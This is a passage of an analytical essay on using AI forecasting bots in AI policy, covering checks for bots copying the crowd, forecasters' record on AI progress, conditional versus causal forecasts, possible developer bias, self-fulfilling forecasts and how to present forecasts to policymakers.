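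Disclosure takes little effort, and Metaculus already requires bots to explain each forecast. These explanations can show which sources a bot used, as when the Financial Times's system listed its market trackers. But a model's explanation may leave out something that influenced the forecast, so a log of the pages and prices that the code put in the prompt is better evidence. Publishing such logs immediately would let competitors copy a bot's research, so a site might release them only after the question closes.

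The most direct check for copying is to ask each bot the same question with and without the crowd's forecast, as ForecastBench does with its own models. If the answer moves from 40% without the forecast to the crowd's 60% with it, the bot is mostly repeating the crowd, and the site can use the 40% in its aggregate. Asking twice roughly doubles the cost of running the bot, to about 22 cents per question for Metaculus's template. The check also requires the owner's cooperation and a search tool that does not find the crowd's forecast elsewhere.

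## Using these forecasts in decisions about AI policy

Companies and researchers already use forecasts in decisions about AI, but the clearest examples relied on human forecasters. Alexander recalls that Google DeepMind used superforecasters to predict risks from one of its models. RAND used aggregate forecasts from a human crowd in its policy research, though members of the crowd may have had help from chatbots.

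Bots have started to appear in grantmaking. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a service in which a grantmaker enters an application and several options, such as no, partial or full funding. The bot then forecasts how much each option would change the outcome the applicant wants. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it doesn't show that the forecasts led to better grants.

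Language models can also shape policy advice by drafting it, even when they don't submit probabilities. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises US policymakers on how to use forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Three language models wrote most of the draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised their work.

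Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, cites a Cabinet Office finding that 37% of UK government departments were actively using AI. That figure covers every kind of use, so it doesn't show how many departments use AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. One reason is that an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would change that chance.

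### The record on AI progress

Most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts against what happened:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
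| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

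According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Each of these famous mathematics problems carries a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median estimate of about 2054 for such a result, and Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027.

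Bots contributed to the 5% forecast, but it is hard to tell how accurate they are on AI questions in general. The headline scores that Wilson reports for summer 2026 combine all subjects, and a separate score for AI would be very noisy because a tournament has so few questions on each subject. A good overall record does not establish that bots forecast AI questions well. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested four language models on 150 questions, divided equally among categories, and found that their forecasting ability depended on the type of question.

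Forecasting habits that help with other subjects may cause errors with AI. Metaculus's bot template includes an instruction to lean towards the status quo, which is sensible for wars and elections. In AI, the status quo is rapid improvement, so a bot that expects little change will forecast too low. Todd blames the low forecasts on two errors. Forecasters assumed that the faster progress since 2024 would partly fade, and they expected test scores to rise by a steady number of points, even though an increase from 2% to 4% is often as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

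### Bad luck or bad forecasting

According to Alexander, some experts see no problem with the record. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so a good forecaster will sometimes look foolish. If forecasters correctly give ten unrelated events a 5% chance each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will happen, and people will remember it.

The Millennium Problem forecast should still somewhat reduce confidence in the forecasters' calibration. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that these forecasters are well calibrated on AI, and thinks that if they are not, events they put at 5% happen 20% of the time. After one such event happens, the reader should be only 50% sure, because 0.8 × 0.05 equals 0.2 × 0.2. This calculation assumes that the question was chosen in advance. The evidence is weaker if the reader heard about the forecast only because it failed.

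A run of forecasts that are all too low is more worrying. If five unrelated outcomes each had an even chance of landing above the forecast, all five would do so only 3% of the time. But the questions in Todd's review are related, because one jump in AI model quality can raise mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together. If one common cause decided all five outcomes, they would all land above the forecast half the time.

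A better test is a set of questions that someone fixed before the results were known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews such a survey, in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
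| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. Seven coin flips would produce at least five heads 23% of the time, so this isn't clear evidence of bias. The revenue forecast was far too low. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused only part of the error.

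The survey supports the experts' reply, but only for a particular group. Its organizers recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. As a group, the respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Todd, who was more bullish than most people on a different panel, still expected only 32% by the end of 2026. People who followed AI closely did better than the superforecasters on similar questions, so the superforecasters' low forecasts seem to reflect more than bad luck.

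A site should measure the error separately for each kind of AI question and correct only the kinds with a consistent bias, rather than raise every AI forecast. An earlier analysis published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found that forecasts in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress were too low for test scores but too high for computing power and, to a lesser extent, for economic indicators.

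### Questions that take years to resolve

The bots' good results come from questions that resolve within weeks or months. Many policy questions are about the next decade, such as whether AI will put most office staff out of work by 2035. Nobody will be able to score a bot's forecast on that question for years, and by then the bot's owner will have replaced the model many times.

Forecasts of AGI show how unstable long-range estimates can be. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. A survey a year earlier had put it at 2060. The researchers in the later survey put the full automation of labor at 2116, although the two milestones sound similar. Changes in wording alone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues also cite a review of 95 past predictions about AI, in which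 experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

Sarma and colleagues rate specific predicted dates as weak evidence and trends in computing power and investment as much stronger evidence. A policymaker can use a forecast of next year's computing capacity largely unchanged. A forecast of the year AGI arrives is better used to choose which situations to plan for. Defense planners prepare for some unlikely attacks because the damage would be so great, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating an early arrival of AGI the same way.

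### The effect of a law

Policymakers usually want to know what difference a policy would make, which is a causal forecast. A conditional forecast only gives the probability of an outcome if the policy is adopted. Comparing conditional forecasts with and without the policy can suggest that it raises the probability of the outcome when it would actually lower it, or the reverse.

Suppose a legislature is considering a law requiring a license to train the largest AI models, and there is a 20% chance of a scare before the vote, such as a near miss at an AI company. A scare would make the law more likely to pass and would also mean a serious incident is more likely next year.

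| | Chance the law passes | Chance of an incident with the law | Chance of an incident without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scare (20% likely) | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| No scare (80% likely) | 5% | 3% | 4% |

The law reduces the risk of an incident by a quarter whether or not there is a scare. Yet a perfect forecaster asked the conditional question would put the chance of an incident at 23.3% if the law passes and 7.4% if it doesn't, so the law would seem to triple the risk. This is because a scare precedes 75% of the cases in which the law passes, but only about 10% of those in which it fails.

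To find the law's effect, the forecaster has to use the same chance of a scare with and without the law. With the law, the chance of an incident is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3%, or 8.4%. Without it, the chance is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4%, or 11.2%. The law therefore prevents about 3 incidents in every 100 such years.

FutureSearch found the same pattern in a real model's answers. It asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage, depending on whether the US passed a pause on training the most advanced models before the end of 2026. The model's forecasts were 62% if the pause passed and 8% if it didn't. Its forecast for the pause itself was only 1.5%, and its explanation was that a government hostile to a pause would change its mind so quickly only after a severe shock. The forecasts may be reasonable, but a policymaker who treated the difference between 62% and 8% as the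 effect of a pause would wrongly conclude that a pause makes such damage more likely.

Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions to make them more useful to decision-makers. The licensing example shows that conditional questions could make advice worse unless they account for common causes.

One way to do that is to ask for separate forecasts with and without a scare, then combine them as above. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no factors would produce 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, far too many for human forecasters but feasible for a bot. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method also depends on choosing the right factors. Forecasters should not hold fixed a factor that the law changes, such as how many safety inspectors companies hire, because part of the law's effect may come through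 it.

With so many combinations, a bot's probabilities also need to be consistent with each other. In the licensing example, the law has a 16% chance of passing, so the overall chance of an incident has to be 0.16 × 23.3% + 0.84 × 7.4%, or about 10%. A bot that gave the same two conditional forecasts but put the overall chance at 15% would imply that the law had nearly a 50% chance of passing.

Language models often make such mistakes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about events constructed from stock returns and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting contradictions between their answers. The contradictions grew when the events had richer logical links, and irrelevant details could make them ten times as large. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the rule used in the 10% calculation and found that the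 most consistent was about 4.5 times as consistent as the least. Persistent inconsistency was also a sign that a model's answers were wrong, so a site could use these checks to flag unreliable forecasts before the questions resolve.

FutureSearch's simpler approach is to tell the bot to imagine advising the person who will decide, and to forecast the outcome under each option. FutureSearch expects this to work only if a specific person is deciding, supplies the relevant background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A grant usually meets all four conditions, but a law seldom does, because hundreds of legislators decide, often after long delays, and can later amend it. FutureSearch judged the method mainly by reading the bot's reasoning, and the track record it cites is for the underlying forecaster, not for this method.

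Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested bots on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The bots seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought that current bots were still behind top superforecasters, but would not guess how they compared with an average smart person. The institute is preparing a new benchmark.

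Testing causal forecasts is harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the law. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on many times. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) studies real policy changes on the Chinese social network Weibo. It uses earlier trends to estimate what would have happened without each change. Language models and 12 people then answered questions about whether the change raised, lowered or barely affected activity. This is closer to real policy than a game, but the correct answers are estimates, and the 40 questions cover only five policy changes.

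### Bots that forecast their own developers

Nearly all of the top bots in spring 2026 used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and one of the questions that season was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing. A policymaker might ask the same bots whether OpenAI will have a serious safety incident or whether Congress will regulate it, and OpenAI, which trained the model, has an interest in the answers.

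A model's forecasts could favor its developer without anyone intending it. The model may have learned a lot from the developer's own announcements, or training that makes it speak politely about the company might also make its forecasts too favorable. Alexander mentions the risk of bias from a technology company or from a government that imposes its views on AI models, but does not cite a test of either.

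A site could look for such bias by comparing models from different companies. Suppose two groups of bots gave these forecasts of a serious incident within a year:

| | Incident at OpenAI | Incident at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bots using OpenAI's models | 10% | 14% |
| Bots using Anthropic's models | 16% | 12% |

Each group is more favorable to its own developer, by 6 points for OpenAI and 2 points for Anthropic. If the first group were just more optimistic about AI companies in general, it would give lower numbers in both columns. The pattern could have a reason other than bias, such as a model knowing more about its own developer. To find out, the site would have to check which group was more accurate, which takes much longer. For events that happen about 13% of the time, measuring a group's average error to within 4 points would take around 270 resolved questions.

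This comparison can't reveal a bias that all AI companies share. Each company might prefer its model's forecasts to make strict regulation look unlikely or harmful. For questions about regulation, the site should compare the bots with human forecasters who have no financial stake in the result.

Companies can also influence how a question resolves. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own published risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI dropped one of them, persuasion, from its framework during the year, so nobody could score that question. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions without the contributing mathematicians' knowledge. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic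 to draft their own report, which shows how difficult full independence has become.

A conflict of interest is a reason to publish which company's model produced a forecast and to look for independent evidence, especially when the forecast favors that company. But it doesn't prove that the forecast is wrong. Company leaders, for example, have obvious reasons to exaggerate AI's progress, yet by Todd's count their forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters.

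### When a forecast changes the outcome

Forecasts about AI can affect how AI develops. Sarma and colleagues point out that predictions of fast progress attract money and talent, which may speed it up, while predictions of slow progress may make governments complacent. They give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Pérez-Ortiz warns that AI forecasts could become self-fulfilling by influencing decision-makers, markets and public opinion.

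A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a ministry will tighten its safety rules if the published chance of an AI incident is at least 15%. The true chance is 20% under the old rules and 8% under the tighter ones. If a site publishes 15% or more, the ministry tightens the rules and the chance falls to 8%. If the site publishes a lower number, the ministry does nothing and the chance stays at 20%, so no number the site could publish would be correct.

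The usual scoring rules no longer reward honest forecasts in this situation. A forecaster whose forecast triggers the decision gets the best expected Brier score by publishing exactly 15%, even though the true chance is not 15% under either set of rules. The site can avoid this by asking for a separate forecast under each set of rules and scoring only the one for the rules that the ministry adopts. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance of an incident under the old rules is then not penalized if the ministry adopts the new rules and no incident follows.

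If officials act on a forecast, people who care about the decision will try to change the forecast. In the same example, a company that wants to avoid the tighter rules only has to keep the forecast below 15%. If the forecast comes from a market, the company can bet on No and treat any losses as a lobbying expense. Under the Kelly model, it could push a market containing $100,000 from 18% to 14% by betting about $28,600, and would lose only about $1,300 on average if the true probability was 18%.

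Bots give a company another way to manipulate the combined forecast. Many bots read the same news services, so a misleading article that one service picks up could shift dozens of forecasts without the company placing a bet or opening an account.

A fixed threshold makes manipulation more attractive because a small change in the forecast can reverse the decision. Officials could instead increase their response gradually with the forecast, or tie it to events. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing policy when AI completes software projects that take several weeks, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. These events are harder to fake than a market price. But AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own research, so a government would need a way to check that evidence.

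### Two forecasts of an AI treaty

Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander's political allies had just committed much of their money and effort to such a treaty. Alexander did not give up on it despite the low forecasts.

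The two systems' forecasts are modest evidence that the treaty is unlikely, but almost no evidence about how unlikely. Their agreement shows less than it seems to, because they may use similar models and read the same news. They also differ by a factor of more than two, which matters to someone deciding whether a long shot is worth the money. It would take roughly 400 similar questions to tell from the outcomes whether forecasts of 1% or 2.2% were more accurate, and fewer AI treaties than that have ever been proposed.

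As Alexander reports it, the question has no deadline, though a treaty is much more likely by 2040 than by 2027. A treaty enforced by human inspectors would not count, so the forecasts are little help in estimating the chance of some other agreement to slow AI.

One of Alexander's two reasons for setting the forecasts aside is that the treaty is probably unlike the questions AI forecasters have been shown to answer well. This is largely right. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also think that AI does well on questions with plenty of data and struggles with geopolitical questions that have little, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that view. But an unfamiliar question is a reason to be less certain in both directions, so the true chance could be 10% or 0.1%.

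The other reason is that AI experts, including many in Alexander's own movement, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters, but that record is mostly about technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checked a well-known 2021 forecast of AI's development up to 2026 and found that the technical predictions held up while most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't. Nardo belongs to the same community, which makes this criticism of its record more credible. Success at predicting AI's abilities is therefore a poor reason to trust someone's view of which agreements the US and China will sign.

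Part of the argument still holds, because if bots underestimate how quickly AI will advance, they may also underestimate how soon governments will feel pressure to control it. That could justify raising the estimated probability of the treaty, perhaps to several percent, but not treating the treaty as likely. Alexander concedes that it looks bad to reject AI forecasts the first time they conflict with a cherished belief. It would be fairer to decide, before seeing the forecasts, which questions AI can answer.

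Even if the 1% forecast is right, the campaign could be worthwhile. Its value to a donor depends on how much the money would raise the chance of a treaty. Suppose a campaign costs $50 million and the donor values a treaty at $20 billion. The campaign breaks even if it raises the chance by a quarter of a percentage point, for example from 1% to 1.25%. Neither system was asked to estimate this increase. If donors gave up because of the 1% forecast, a treaty would become even less likely.

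### What to show a policymaker

A policymaker who sees only a combined probability can't tell whether people and bots agree. For the licensing law, a more useful summary might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Chance of a serious incident next year if the legislature does not pass the law, with everything else as it is now |
| Human aggregate | 11%, from 24 people who could not see the bots' forecasts |
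| Bot aggregate | 5%, from 18 bots |
| Models behind the bots | OpenAI 14, Anthropic 3, Google 1 |
| Record on similar questions | 22 resolved questions about AI incidents; people's forecasts averaged 2 points too low and bots' 4 points too low |

The list of models matters because 14 of the 18 bots could share one company's errors or biases. "Similar questions" should mean questions with the same subject, time span and form. The summary should also state how many questions the record covers, since an average error over 22 rare events could easily be due to luck.

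Officials should write down their own forecasts before they see the summary. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) argues that much of the value of forecasting comes from the thinking it requires, which people miss if they just ask a machine for the answer. Officials who have already made an estimate are also better able to notice when the bots have overlooked something.

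The last thing to show is how the decision changes across the range of forecasts. Suppose an incident would cost $10 billion and the law would cost $150 million a year. The table gives the law's expected net benefit in millions of dollars:

| The law's effect on the risk | Bots' forecast (5%) | Equal mix (8%) | People's forecast (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by a tenth | −100 | −70 | −40 |
| Cuts it by a quarter | −25 | +50 | +125 |
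| Cuts it by half | +100 | +250 | +400 |

If the law cuts the risk by a quarter, it is worth passing under the human forecast but not under the bots' forecast. The equal mix also supports passing it, so an official who saw only the mix would miss the disagreement. In the other two rows, all three forecasts lead to the same decision, so the weight given to the bots doesn't matter. An official with this table would learn more from research into how well licensing works than from another round of forecasts.
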